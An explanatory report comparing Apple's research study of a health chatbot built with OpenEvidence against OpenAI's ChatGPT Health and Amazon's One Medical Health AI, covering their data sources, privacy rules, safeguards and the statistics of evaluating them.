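# Apple's health AI study compared with ChatGPT Health and Amazon Health AI

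## What Apple, OpenAI and Amazon offer

A consumer health assistant is a chatbot that answers medical questions from the general public, often with access to the user's own health data. OpenAI and Amazon both released one as a public product in 2026. Apple's chatbot, which opened on 15 November 2026, is available only to people who enrol in a research project, the Apple Health AI Usage Study (the Apple study), and Apple will accept at most 200,000 of them. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, about 1,500 times Apple's limit.

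Apple says it wants to learn what makes people trust a health AI tool, how good the answers are, whether people understand them and what they do next. It wants the results to guide the design of health AI "for Apple and the industry", but its announcement names no product or release date. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*, noted that Apple could use the findings to develop products. That is a natural reading of Apple's phrase, but Apple has said nothing more specific.

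### The technology in plain words

All three assistants run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and write replies a word or part of a word at a time. An LLM can write fluently about a thyroid result and still be wrong. Apple concedes that consumer health tools of this kind "may at times offer responses that are incomplete or unclear", and gives this as a reason for doing research.

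The usual remedy is grounding. Before the model writes, software retrieves relevant documents or records and places them next to the user's question, so the model can base its answer on them and often cite them. The companies ground their answers in different material. Apple's study uses medical literature. The answers come from OpenEvidence, a company whose AI answers clinicians' questions from sources such as *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and participants see links to the peer-reviewed papers behind each answer. OpenEvidence reserves its full service for health professionals and writes for them, so Apple uses its own technology to put the answers into everyday language, as ABC News reported in *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026).

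OpenAI and Amazon use the word "grounded" mainly to refer to the user's own history. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) promised conversations grounded in the records and apps that a user connects, and Amazon described its assistant's guidance as grounded in each patient's medical history. Journal citations help prevent medically unsound advice, while a list of diagnoses and prescriptions helps prevent advice that is sound in general but wrong for the patient, such as a decongestant for someone with high blood pressure. Participants in the Apple study can choose to add some of this personal grounding by sharing their data. A model can still misread either kind of material.

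Most of the personal data comes from electronic health records and HealthKit. An electronic health record is the digital chart that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient, with diagnoses, medications, lab results and clinicians' notes. HealthKit is Apple's system for storing health data on the iPhone and sharing it with apps the user permits. It holds data such as resting heart rate, sleep, activity and, for some people, lab results. HealthKit matters beyond Apple's study because ChatGPT users who connect "Apple Health" give OpenAI access to their HealthKit data.

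### Five launches in 2026

OpenAI moved first, announcing ChatGPT Health on 7 January. It is a separate space inside ChatGPT for health conversations. OpenAI opened a waitlist but admitted only a small group of early users. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not apply. The company planned to reach everyone else "in the coming weeks", but the rollout took longer.

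Amazon followed on 21 January, releasing Health AI to members of One Medical, according to *Amazon One Medical launches new agentic AI tool* (McGrath, 2026). One Medical, a primary care company that Amazon bought for $3.9 billion, already had members' records that the assistant could use. Some members had been trying a test version since early 2025.

On 10 March, Amazon extended Health AI to Amazon.com and its shopping app, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's Health AI agent is now on its website and app* (2026). Customers no longer needed a One Medical membership or a subscription to Prime, Amazon's paid loyalty programme. The headline of The Next Web's *Amazon’s Health AI is now open to all US customers* (2026) slightly overstated the change. Amazon described a gradual rollout in which customers signed up, waited for an email and then created a health profile, and it aimed to give all US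 customers access "soon".

OpenAI made its health feature generally available in the United States on 23 July, six and a half months after opening the waitlist. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated space, so the company now lets ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. It also renamed the feature from ChatGPT Health to Health in ChatGPT.

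Apple's study was the last of the three to appear, on 15 November, and has the strictest entry requirements. Participants must live in the United States, be at least 21 and own an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model that can run Apple's AI features.

Amazon and OpenAI also tested their products, Amazon for about a year with a limited group of members and OpenAI for half a year with its early users. A study differs from a direct launch because people consent to join as research participants, and the company states what it wants to measure before it decides on a product. In a direct launch, people join as customers, and the company can mostly keep what it learns from them to itself.

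The table shows the three services as Apple, OpenAI and Amazon describe them, with one later addition to Amazon's.

| Service | Who can use it | What data it can read | Can it arrange care? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple study | Up to 200,000 enrolled US participants aged 21 or over, with an iPhone 15 Pro or later | HealthKit data the participant chooses to share | Not a stated function; may suggest contacting a provider | Research study |
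| ChatGPT Health | Logged-in US users aged 18 or over, on the web and iOS, on free and paid personal plans | Apple Health; records from supported US hospital systems, One Medical and the lab-testing company Function Health | Not a stated function; helps users prepare for visits | Product |
| Amazon Health AI | US customers, with no membership needed | Medical records, with consent, through a nationwide exchange; relevant health purchases on Amazon | Yes: One Medical visits, prescription renewals, Zocdoc bookings | Product |

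Amazon owns the medical practice One Medical, so Health AI can connect users to a clinician there by message, by video or in person when a conversation calls for one. A remote visit costs $29 for people without a membership, and eligible Prime members get up to five message consultations free as an introductory offer. In September, the booking service Zocdoc also began making its providers bookable through Health AI, according to Pennic (2026) in *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable Across Gemini*.

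### How many people ask chatbots about their health

The companies are responding to an existing habit. OpenAI says that over 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health each week in January, and more than 300 million did in July. That is a rise of about 30%, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* also reported growth. The January figure covered "health and wellness" questions and the July figure "health-related" ones, so they may not measure exactly the same thing. Both count anyone who types a health question into ChatGPT, a far larger group than the people who have connected their medical records.

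Independent surveys give firmer figures for the United States. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults in late June. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026) show that 51% use chatbots for any purpose, so roughly two in three American chatbot users ask them about health. Overall use was up only slightly from 49% in February, so if OpenAI's count is sound, much of its growth probably came from other countries or from existing users who started to ask about their health.

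In a May poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 29% of adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reported an earlier poll, in which 32% said they had done so in the past year.

Among people who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini, the next most popular, according to a January survey by the market research firm EMARKETER (*OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*).

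Younger and more educated adults are more likely to use chatbots for health. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults under 30 did so, against 17% of those aged 65 and over, and 44% of college graduates did, against 23% of people with a high school education or less. The evidence on income is mixed. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults used chatbots this way, while KFF found monthly use at about three in ten across income groups. Pew counted anyone who ever does it and KFF counted regular users, which may explain part of the difference. A minority turn to chatbots because they can't easily get care. In KFF's March poll, 19% of those who used AI for health information named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% named the lack of a regular provider.

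Of the chatbot health users in the Pew survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful and only 5% found it of little or no use. These ratings measure satisfaction, and a person who got a wrong answer may never find out. KFF's results give some reason for worry, since 69% of monthly users were confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI, compared with 51% of people who used it occasionally or never. The surveys cannot show whether practice improved regular users' judgment or only raised their confidence.

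People are less enthusiastic about sharing personal data, which all three companies invite them to do. Among people who use chatbots for health, 29% told Pew they would be extremely or very comfortable giving a chatbot personal health information. Another 42% would be somewhat comfortable, and 26% would be uncomfortable.

### Privacy law, medical devices and research review

In the United States, the legal protection of health information depends on who holds it. The country's health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors but not most consumer apps. Amazon, which runs a medical practice, says that all interactions with Health AI take place in a HIPAA-compliant environment. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT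 Health as HIPAA compliant. OpenAI relies instead on protections it designed itself. The same lab result can therefore have different legal protection in the two services.

US medical device law can also apply to software, depending largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker gives it. Software offered for diagnosing or treating disease can fall under the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and devices. The companies choose their words accordingly. Apple says its study app is not meant to diagnose or treat any condition, and OpenAI said the same of ChatGPT Health in January. Amazon says Health AI is not intended for diagnosis or treatment "without the support of a care provider", a looser wording that suits a company with clinicians available.

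Disclaimers do not change what people ask chatbots. A quarter of American adults told Pew that they use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

Research on people has a further safeguard, the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews a study to protect its participants. It weighs the risks and checks what people will be told before they agree to take part. A company doesn't need an IRB to release a product. OpenAI had physicians test Health in ChatGPT before the July launch. Amazon's clinical team evaluated Health AI on a large set of artificial conversations, requiring it to match or exceed clinicians on safety-critical decisions. Both companies chose their own tests and decided when the results were good enough.

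## How Apple's study works and what it can measure

In what Apple calls a virtual study, people enrol, ask questions and give feedback on their own phones. Pifer Parduhn reported that Apple and OpenEvidence announced the study at HLTH, a health technology conference in Las Vegas. Apple plans to run it for more than 12 months, according to Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026).

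### What a participant does

A person downloads the study app, reads about the study and chooses whether to enrol. Apple says participants need iOS 26 or later, besides meeting the age, residence and phone requirements. Technopolis News lists the iPhone 15 as the minimum phone instead of the iPhone 15 Pro, but the standard iPhone 15 can't run Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that the study requires.

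Participants must consent to join, but Apple did not include the consent form in its announcement. Apple promises that participants decide whether to share HealthKit data or survey responses. In its separate Research app, Apple lets people stop sharing data with any study at any time. The new study has its own app, and Apple does not explain in the announcement how participants can withdraw.

The participant then asks an everyday health question. Apple's screenshots in GadgetBond's *Apple launches Health AI Study with OpenEvidence* (2026) include suggested questions for people who aren't sure where to start. OpenEvidence's system produces an answer from medical literature, Apple's software rewords it, and the participant reads the result with links to the source papers.

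Participants who share HealthKit data can get more personal replies. In an example from ABC News, someone who asks how to improve their resting heart rate receives advice that takes their own measurements into account. The screenshots also show an AI-written summary of the user's health metrics.

A person who describes crushing chest pain to a health app should call an ambulance. Apple says its app has guardrails "intended to detect certain concerning questions" and to suggest that the participant follow up with a provider or other resources. This is a form of escalation, in which an assistant tells the user to see a clinician or hands the case to one. Apple doesn't list the questions that trigger the suggestion. Technopolis News wrote that the app will direct users toward specific providers, but Apple's announcement doesn't mention referrals to a particular doctor or clinic.

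Participants can rate the answer afterwards. The study also includes surveys, which ABC News calls occasional and Technopolis News calls monthly. Apple also wants to find out whether the app helps people prepare for appointments. For example, someone puzzled by a blood test might use it to learn what the test measures and arrive with better questions.

### What OpenEvidence supplies and what Apple adds

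OpenEvidence makes a medical search engine for clinicians. The app is free but requires a National Provider Identifier, which identifies US health care providers, according to AppFollow's *OpenEvidence*, a copy of the app's store listing. The company says in the listing that the app supports "high-stakes clinical decisions at the point of care". In marketing that appears in Japanese in Spark by MWM's *OpenEvidence*, the company says 40% of US physicians use OpenEvidence.

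The same marketing promises answers with citations from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and more than 300 journals, but it is unclear whether that number includes the two named. It also advertises a partnership with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which publishes cancer treatment guidelines. Apple also lists *Nature* as a source. None of this establishes which journals are licensed. A company can search the free summaries of many journals without permission to use the full articles, but a summary often leaves out which patients a trial excluded or how often a side effect occurred.

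To ground an answer in literature, software usually turns the question into a search, finds matching passages and gives the highest-ranked ones to the language model. OpenEvidence's process may differ in detail. ABC News describes its AI as "trained on" medical journals, but training changes the model in advance and is separate from retrieval, which supplies documents when someone asks a question. The linked citations suggest that OpenEvidence relies substantially on retrieval, since models are unreliable at recalling exact references from training alone.

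Even when a link leads to a real paper, the paper may not support the sentence next to it, and its findings may not apply to the person asking. For example, a trial of a blood pressure drug in 50-year-old men may have little relevance to an 85-year-old woman. A doctor can open the paper and check, but most participants will find that it is written for specialists and sometimes behind a paywall.

Clinicians use OpenEvidence for free, so its money has to come from others, whether advertisers, investors or partners such as Apple. Advertising would suit it because drug companies pay to reach people who write prescriptions. In its announcement, Apple doesn't mention advertising in the study app or any payment between the two companies. Participants who ask about cholesterol drugs would have good reason to want to know about both.

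Patients ask a tool made for doctors different questions than doctors do. A doctor whose patient feels dizzy can enter the patient's drug, dose and latest kidney results. The patient may ask only why they feel dizzy, leaving out the tablets they started last week because they see no connection. The literature on dizziness covers everything from dehydration to stroke, and the patient's question does little to narrow the search. A doctor can also discard a bad answer before it reaches anyone, but in Apple's study the answer goes straight to the person it might harm. OpenEvidence's popularity with physicians and its results on accuracy tests are therefore weak evidence that it will serve patients well.

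Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in Apple's announcement that patients' and clinicians' AI tools are "being built and tested in separate worlds". He expects patients to arrive better prepared if they and their clinicians use versions of the same trustworthy tool. Both would then be looking at the same evidence, but they could also share the same mistake, because a doctor who checks a patient's OpenEvidence answer against OpenEvidence isn't getting an independent opinion.

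Landi (2026) reported in *HLTH26* that OpenEvidence provides the underlying clinical AI. Apple designed what it calls the research experience, which includes rewriting the clinical answers in plain language. This rewriting may be why Apple requires phones that can run its AI features, though the company gives no reason. It is also unclear from the announcement which company's software combines HealthKit data with the literature and which company's software detects concerning questions.

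The rewriting deserves as much attention as the retrieval because it can remove important details. Suppose the original answer is that ibuprofen is usually safe for short-term use in adults without kidney disease. Dropping "without kidney disease" to make the answer friendlier would make it easier to read but dangerous for some readers, and the citation beneath it would not change. If a participant then made a bad decision, the cause could be the paper, OpenEvidence's answer, Apple's rewording or the participant's reading of it. Apple would need to keep both versions of the answer to distinguish between these causes.

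### Apple's four research questions

Apple's questions cover trust, response quality, comprehension and everyday health actions. ICT&health's *Apple and OpenEvidence study AI's role in personal health* (2026) pointed out that most assessments of medical AI concentrate on accuracy, while Apple also wants to study the person who receives the answer. Apple has not explained how it will measure any of the four, and ratings and surveys suit some of them better than others.

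It is easy to ask participants whether they trust the answers, but more trust isn't always better, because someone who trusts every answer will trust the wrong ones. John Brownstein, a Harvard professor and ABC News contributor, told the network that researchers need to know whether people trust the answers "appropriately". Apple could test this by having clinicians mark a sample of answers as right or wrong, then checking whether participants trusted the right ones more. It could also record how often people open the citations. If citations raise trust even among people who never open them, some of that trust comes from seeing the links rather than checking the sources.

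Clinicians would also need to assess the quality of responses, because participants can judge whether an answer was clear and relevant but usually can't tell whether it was correct. The clinicians could review a random sample. If they found serious errors in 2% of 2,000 randomly chosen answers, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. According to Technopolis News, OpenEvidence deletes each question and response within 24 hours, so a later review would depend on what text Apple keeps.

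Participants who misread an answer will often say yes if a survey asks whether they understood it. ICT&health notes that readers can take a scientifically accurate answer as more definitive than the evidence allows, and such a reader would still feel well informed. A better test of comprehension is to ask something that depends on it, such as which symptom should make the person stop taking a medicine.

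Of the four, everyday actions are the closest to health and probably the hardest to observe. HealthKit can show whether a participant who shares the data started walking more or sleeping longer, but it generally won't show whether they skipped a dose or put off seeing a doctor about a lump. To learn about those, Apple would have to rely on what participants remember and are willing to report, unless it obtains medical records or follows up with their doctors, neither of which the announcement mentions.

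### What Apple's announcement leaves out

Scientists judge a study largely by its protocol, the document that sets out in advance what the researchers will measure, in whom, and how they will analyse the data. Apple's announcement neither includes nor links to one. It also does not name an IRB or an investigator, or mention a trial registration or comparison group. It quotes Wachter and Sumbul Desai, Apple's vice president of health and fitness, without describing a role for either in running the research. Desai says the findings will help advance "the broader scientific conversation", which suggests that Apple intends to share something, but the company does not commit to publishing or set a date.

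Some of these details may be in the app's consent form, since consent forms commonly name the responsible researcher and the review board. Apple has registered earlier studies. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Apple Health Study* gives a registration number for one, and MedPath's *Apple Heart & Movement Study* records the main outcome Apple chose for another. The new study may already be registered or may be registered later, as registries and the sites that copy them can take time to update.

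Registration matters because Apple will have many possible results to choose from. With four broad questions, repeated surveys, ratings and several types of HealthKit data, analysts could easily make 100 comparisons. At the usual threshold, about five of them would be statistically significant by chance even if there were no real effects. A protocol published beforehand would let outsiders check whether a headline result was the one Apple set out to test.

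### How precise the survey results can be

The study's size is its most impressive feature. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain response, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If half of 200,000 people said that an answer helped them, the margin would be about 0.2 percentage points. With 20,000 people, it would be 0.7 points. A group that makes up 1% of the full sample, such as people with a fairly uncommon disease, would still include 2,000 people and have a margin of 2.2 points.

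These margins account only for random sampling error, and Apple's participants are volunteers. They own fairly recent, expensive iPhones, and they have heard about the study and want to try it. A survey reported by HLTH (2026) found that "healthcare superusers", who track an average of four health metrics, use more care than non-users and often research their problems before an appointment. It also found that AI users are more willing to share health data with technology companies. Apple's study is likely to overrepresent people like these and may underrepresent people who turn to chatbots because they can't afford a doctor. A bad answer could do more harm to people without a doctor because they have nobody to correct it.

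Participants may also drop out. Users often download health apps and quickly abandon them, according to EMARKETER's *AI will power the next phase of health app growth*. If Apple filled all 200,000 places and lost 10% of the remaining participants each month, about 56,000 would be left after a year. At 20% a month, fewer than 14,000 would be left. Getting 20,000 responses to a late survey would therefore be a respectable result.

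Dropout distorts a study's results more when the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose half of 200,000 participants found the app useful. Satisfied participants are more willing to help, so 15% of them answer the final survey, compared with 5% of the others. Apple receives 15,000 favourable replies and 5,000 unfavourable ones, and finds that 75% of respondents liked the app. The calculated margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, but the result is 25 points too high. Recruiting more people under the same conditions would shrink the margin of error without correcting the 25-point error.

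Apple can reduce the bias caused by people leaving the study by comparing them with those who stayed, using their early ratings, age and health data, and by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. This works for differences that Apple has measured, but it can't fully correct for people who left because of something the app never recorded, such as a frightening answer that turned out to be wrong.

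### What an absence of serious harm would mean

If Apple's study found no case among 200,000 people in which an answer caused serious harm, that would be reassuring, but it would not show that the risk is zero. When statisticians observe no cases among *n* people, they use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the rate, which here is 1.5 per 100,000. At that rate, a group of 200,000 would have three cases on average, and about 5% of the time it would have none by chance.

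That is a low risk for any one person. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, a figure EMARKETER also cites. At 1.5 per 100,000, a population of 300 million could have up to 4,500 cases of serious harm over a period as long as the study, though the true number could be far lower. This calculation illustrates scale and doesn't estimate ChatGPT's harm rate, because ChatGPT is a different system with different users.

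The calculation assumes that all 200,000 people join, use the app and are followed until the study ends. It also assumes that one person's harm is independent of another's, that the 300 million resemble the participants in their health and their questions, and that Apple detects every harm. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a participant who delays treatment after a reassuring answer may never connect the two, and one who becomes seriously ill may stop answering surveys. The next table shows how the upper bound grows when the study follows fewer people or misses cases.

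| People followed throughout | Harms detected | Upper bound per 100,000 | Equivalent among 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | All | 1.5 | 4,500 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 10 | 15 | 45,000 |
| 20,000 | All | 15 | 45,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10 | 150 | 450,000 |

In practice, Apple is unlikely to see zero serious health events, because some of the 200,000 participants would die or become seriously ill within a year even without using a chatbot. A little under 1% of Americans die each year. At that rate, about 1,800 participants would die during a 12-month study. A quarter of that rate might be more realistic for a younger and wealthier group, but it would still mean about 450 deaths. Hardly any of them would have anything to do with a chatbot. Investigators would need access to the conversations, and preferably the medical records, to examine the suspicious deaths and find the few in which an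 answer may have contributed.

### Why the study needs a comparison group

Apple also needs to know what would have happened without the app to measure its effect on outcomes other than serious harm. Suppose 30% of participants who ask about a symptom then contact a doctor. If 20% would have done so anyway, the app increased the number seeking care, and if 40% would have, the app reduced it. Apple can't tell which happened from the 30% figure alone. Either change could be good or bad, depending on who needed a doctor.

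Comparing people before and after they join doesn't solve this. They tend to ask about a health problem when it is at its worst, and many problems then improve on their own. A participant whose back pain fades two weeks after a helpful conversation may credit the app for an improvement that would have happened without it. People who sign up for a health study may also be trying to live more healthily, and would have walked more that month anyway.

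The usual solution is to assign people at random. Apple could give half of its volunteers the study app and ask the other half to look for health information as usual, then compare the two groups' decisions. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody has measured, so a sizeable difference in results would probably come from the app. The study's size would then be an advantage. With 100,000 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two percentages near 50% would be about 0.4 percentage points. With 10,000 in each, it would be about 1.4 points, still small enough to detect any effect that would matter to most patients. Dropout could spoil this comparison too, particularly if people without the app lost interest sooner.

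Even without a comparison group, the study could show Apple what people ask, which answers confuse them, how often they open a citation and when they stop using the app. These findings would be useful to know before designing a product, but they could not establish that people who use the app make better decisions than they would have made with a search engine, ChatGPT or a call to a nurse.

Apple could also run experiments inside the app without denying anyone access to it. It could randomly vary whether citations appear above or below an answer, or how simple the wording is, and then test comprehension. Randomization is particularly needed for HealthKit data, because Apple wants to explore how the data affects the relevance of answers and people's understanding of them, but participants choose whether to share it. If those who share understand their answers better, that may be because they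 already knew more about their health. Apple could isolate the effect of the data by enrolling only people who agree to share it and using it for a random half of their questions.

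## How ChatGPT Health and Amazon Health AI work

OpenAI and Amazon built their assistants around the user's own records rather than medical literature. Both assistants also answer general questions from users who haven't connected their records, but neither company promised journal citations with each answer in its launch announcement. The main difference between the two is that ChatGPT can help a user prepare for a doctor's visit, while Amazon's assistant can book one.

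### What ChatGPT can read

According to Fierce Healthcare, ChatGPT can import records from many US hospitals and clinics, including those that use electronic health record software from two large vendors, Epic and Oracle Health. Users can also connect One Medical, Function Health and the health data on their phone, through Apple Health on an iPhone or Health Connect on Android. OpenAI added Health Connect support after the July launch.

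To connect a hospital, the user searches for it in ChatGPT, signs in to its patient portal and agrees to share the records. Someone with records at three hospital systems may have to do this three times, and ChatGPT won't receive records from any hospital they forget. In January, OpenAI named b.well, a company that links health records, as its partner for these connections.

Most fitness devices connect to ChatGPT indirectly. A Garmin watch or an Oura ring can send data to Apple Health or Health Connect, where ChatGPT reads it. Some information gets lost, and a company's own sleep score, for example, may not transfer. The January version also listed apps such as MyFitnessPal, Weight Watchers and Peloton. The July list was shorter, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the company was starting with the sources that offer "the clearest and most broadly useful health context".

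Medical records are often out of date. A medicine can stay on a patient's list long after they stop taking it, so OpenAI asks users to review their conditions and medicines when they connect their records, and to add family history. Their corrections change only their ChatGPT profile, because ChatGPT can't edit a hospital's records or write to Apple Health, according to OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*. This keeps users' mistakes out of hospital records, but patients still have to tell their doctor about valid corrections.

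### How a record becomes part of an answer

Once the records have synced, the user can ask about them in any ChatGPT conversation. If the software classifies the connected data as relevant and the user's settings allow it, ChatGPT uses items such as medications, lab results, recent visits or sleep in its answer. Typing "@Health" makes this more likely. OpenAI doesn't explain how the software selects useful items from a long medical history. The selection matters because an answer can report a test result accurately but leave out the old clinic note that explains it.

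ChatGPT's default permission for using connected data has changed since the launch. In July, ChatGPT asked first, and the user could approve each request or always allow access. By the end of November, the default listed on the help page was "Allow low-risk actions". This is one step more permissive than "Allow read actions", which suggests that ChatGPT can now read connected health data without asking each time. Users can choose "Always ask" to approve each request.

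Users can now get some explanations without typing a question. They can tap a lab result in the Health tab to see what it means and how it has changed over time. ChatGPT may also send an update when new records arrive or when it detects a new trend in the phone's health data. A patient could therefore get ChatGPT's explanation of a result before hearing from the doctor who ordered the test.

### Why OpenAI gave up the separate space

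In the January version, ordinary chats couldn't use health information from the dedicated space. Someone who recorded a nut allergy there and then asked for dinner recipes in the main chat might get a recipe with nuts. This problem was common because early users had most of their health conversations outside the space. They had joined a waitlist to try the feature, so the general public might have used the space even less. A member of OpenAI's health team told reporters that the arrangement "really wasn't working", since people find it hard to separate their health from the rest of their lives.

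In the July version, ChatGPT can account for a dietary restriction when suggesting a restaurant, or a recent injury when helping plan a family weekend. The Health tab remains for managing accounts and browsing records.

The redesign also made it harder for the software to decide when to use health data. Nearly every question inside a health space is about health, but across the whole of ChatGPT, the software has to determine that a user's heart condition is relevant to a question about a hiking route and not to one about a spreadsheet. Health data is also less separate from other chats, because conversations that use it can now create memories that ChatGPT uses elsewhere, unless the user turns memory off or keeps health chats in a project with its own memory.

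### Which models answer

OpenAI has changed the models behind these answers several times since July. At launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health. In August, free users moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster and cheaper than Sol, with a "Think" button for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

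GPT-6 followed in October. Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, reported that every plan would get it. Plus and the more expensive plans would use GPT-6 Sol, while the free plan and the cheaper Go plan would use GPT-6 Luna, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). But OpenAI's late-October help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for the free and Go plans, so it is unclear which Luna model free users get now.

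The most recent change came in late November, when OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for ordinary chat (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*). OpenAI limited Sol to paying users in the earlier releases and has probably done so again.

Two people with identical lab results can therefore get answers from different models because only one of them pays. OpenAI had physicians test the health feature before its July release, but most users no longer get the July models by default. The newer models may well be better, but the earlier tests can't show that.

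### Where ChatGPT's help ends

OpenAI has physicians who advise it and test its models, but none who treat ChatGPT's users. When someone may need care, ChatGPT can therefore only advise them to see a doctor or go to an emergency department, and they have to seek that care themselves. Before an appointment, it can summarise what has changed since the last one, suggest questions and compare the options a doctor has mentioned. Afterwards, it can put the doctor's note into plain language.

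OpenAI may be moving beyond explanation. It offers some subscribers an AI agent, called a "dot", that carries out tasks for them. A dot can find a sweater or a hotel and, for some US subscribers, pay for it once the user approves, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. At the end of November, OpenAI was making connected health data available to dots. Since a dot can book a hotel, it might also be able to book a doctor's appointment, but OpenAI doesn't list this among the health feature's functions.

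### How Amazon obtains medical records

Amazon gets records through health information exchanges, networks that hospitals, clinics and laboratories use to share patients' data. Amazon describes a single nationwide system, while Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* refers to state exchanges. The United States has many state, regional and national networks, and not every provider takes part, so how many of a patient's records Health AI can retrieve probably depends on where the patient has received care.

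The customer first creates an Amazon health profile, protected by two-step authentication, and then gives One Medical permission to fetch their medical history, medications, lab results and clinical notes. This is less work than signing in to each hospital's portal, and it may find records the customer has forgotten. But exchanges commonly match records to people by details such as name and date of birth, so a record can go missing or end up with the wrong person.

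Health AI can also use information about relevant health purchases on Amazon, such as vitamins or blood pressure monitors. These purchases are weaker evidence than a prescription, since a customer may have bought the monitor for a parent.

Amazon gives the example of a patient with asthma who develops a cough during flu season. Health AI considers the diagnosis, current medicines and past flare-ups, then asks questions to distinguish a routine cough from something more serious. Prakash Bulusu, the chief technology officer of Amazon Health Services, said Health AI pointed out in their first session that Bulusu had forgotten to complete the lab tests from an annual check-up months earlier. Bulusu then booked an appointment and had the tests done.

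### Agents that check other agents

Amazon's Health AI combines several AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks as well as write text. A core agent talks to the patient, and sub-agents handle particular workflows. Auditor agents review conversations in real time, sentinel agents monitor the system, and cases can go to human clinicians for review. The agents run on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers a choice of AI models, so Amazon can use different models for different tasks. Customers can't tell from Amazon's launch announcements which model is answering or when Amazon replaces it, because the announcements don't name the models.

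Amazon also doesn't explain whether an auditor can stop a bad answer before the patient reads it. Even if it can, it will help less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the core agent. Amazon hasn't published how often the core agent makes errors or how many the auditors catch, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the core agent gives a seriously wrong answer once in 100 conversations and the auditors catch 90% of those errors. Patients would then see a serious error once in 1,000 conversations. If the auditors run on similar models and miss many of the same errors, they might catch only half, and patients would see a serious error once in 200 conversations.

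Andrew Diamond, One Medical's chief medical officer, said in March that automated checks evaluated every interaction and sent only a fraction to a group of clinicians. This saves clinicians a lot of time, but if they see only the conversations that the software flags, they won't find errors in the rest. They would also need to read a random sample of the conversations that weren't flagged, and Diamond didn't say whether they do.

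As a further safeguard, Amazon's Health AI directs customers to a human provider when it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. This works only when the system detects its own uncertainty, and language models can be wrong without any sign of doubt.

### Booking, renewals and handover

According to Fierce Healthcare's January article *Amazon One Medical releases agentic health AI assistant for members*, Amazon's assistant "is able to take action in a way that ChatGPT cannot". It can help a patient choose between a virtual visit, an in-person appointment and urgent care, and then book a One Medical visit, often for the same or next day. For example, it might recommend an in-person visit for a recurring urinary tract infection.

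Amazon's Health AI doesn't prescribe drugs. It sends prescription renewal requests to a One Medical provider, who can notice if the patient is overdue for a blood test or no longer needs the drug. The patient chooses Amazon Pharmacy or another pharmacy.

When Health AI hands a patient over to a clinician, the patient decides whether to send the clinician a summary of the chat. Diamond explained that some people tell an AI things they would not be comfortable telling their doctor. The summary goes to the clinician along with relevant details from the medical record, such as medicines and allergies. Patients who decline to send it have to explain the problem again and may leave out something important. According to Amazon, the conversation does not automatically become part of the medical record.

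Amazon wants to extend this handover to specialists at partner health systems such as Rush and Cleveland Clinic, and to add AI coaching on nutrition and exercise. For now, the handover mainly suits problems that a primary care clinician can handle.

### Prices, availability and use

ChatGPT's health feature is still available only in the United States. By the end of November, OpenAI was extending it from the web and iPhone to Android and the desktop app. At the July launch, users had to be at least 18. The help page now has instructions for parents on turning the feature off for linked teen accounts, which implies that some teenagers can use it.

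Amazon lists no charge for chatting with Health AI, but it charges for consultations with clinicians. Eligible Prime members get five free message consultations, which cover more than 30 common conditions, such as colds, pink eye and acid reflux, and can be shared with their family. After those, they pay $29 per consultation like other customers, which includes 14 days of follow-up messages. One Medical membership, which includes 24-hour virtual care, costs Prime members $99 a year and everyone else $199. A Prime member who expects to pay for at least four consultations a year would spend less by joining.

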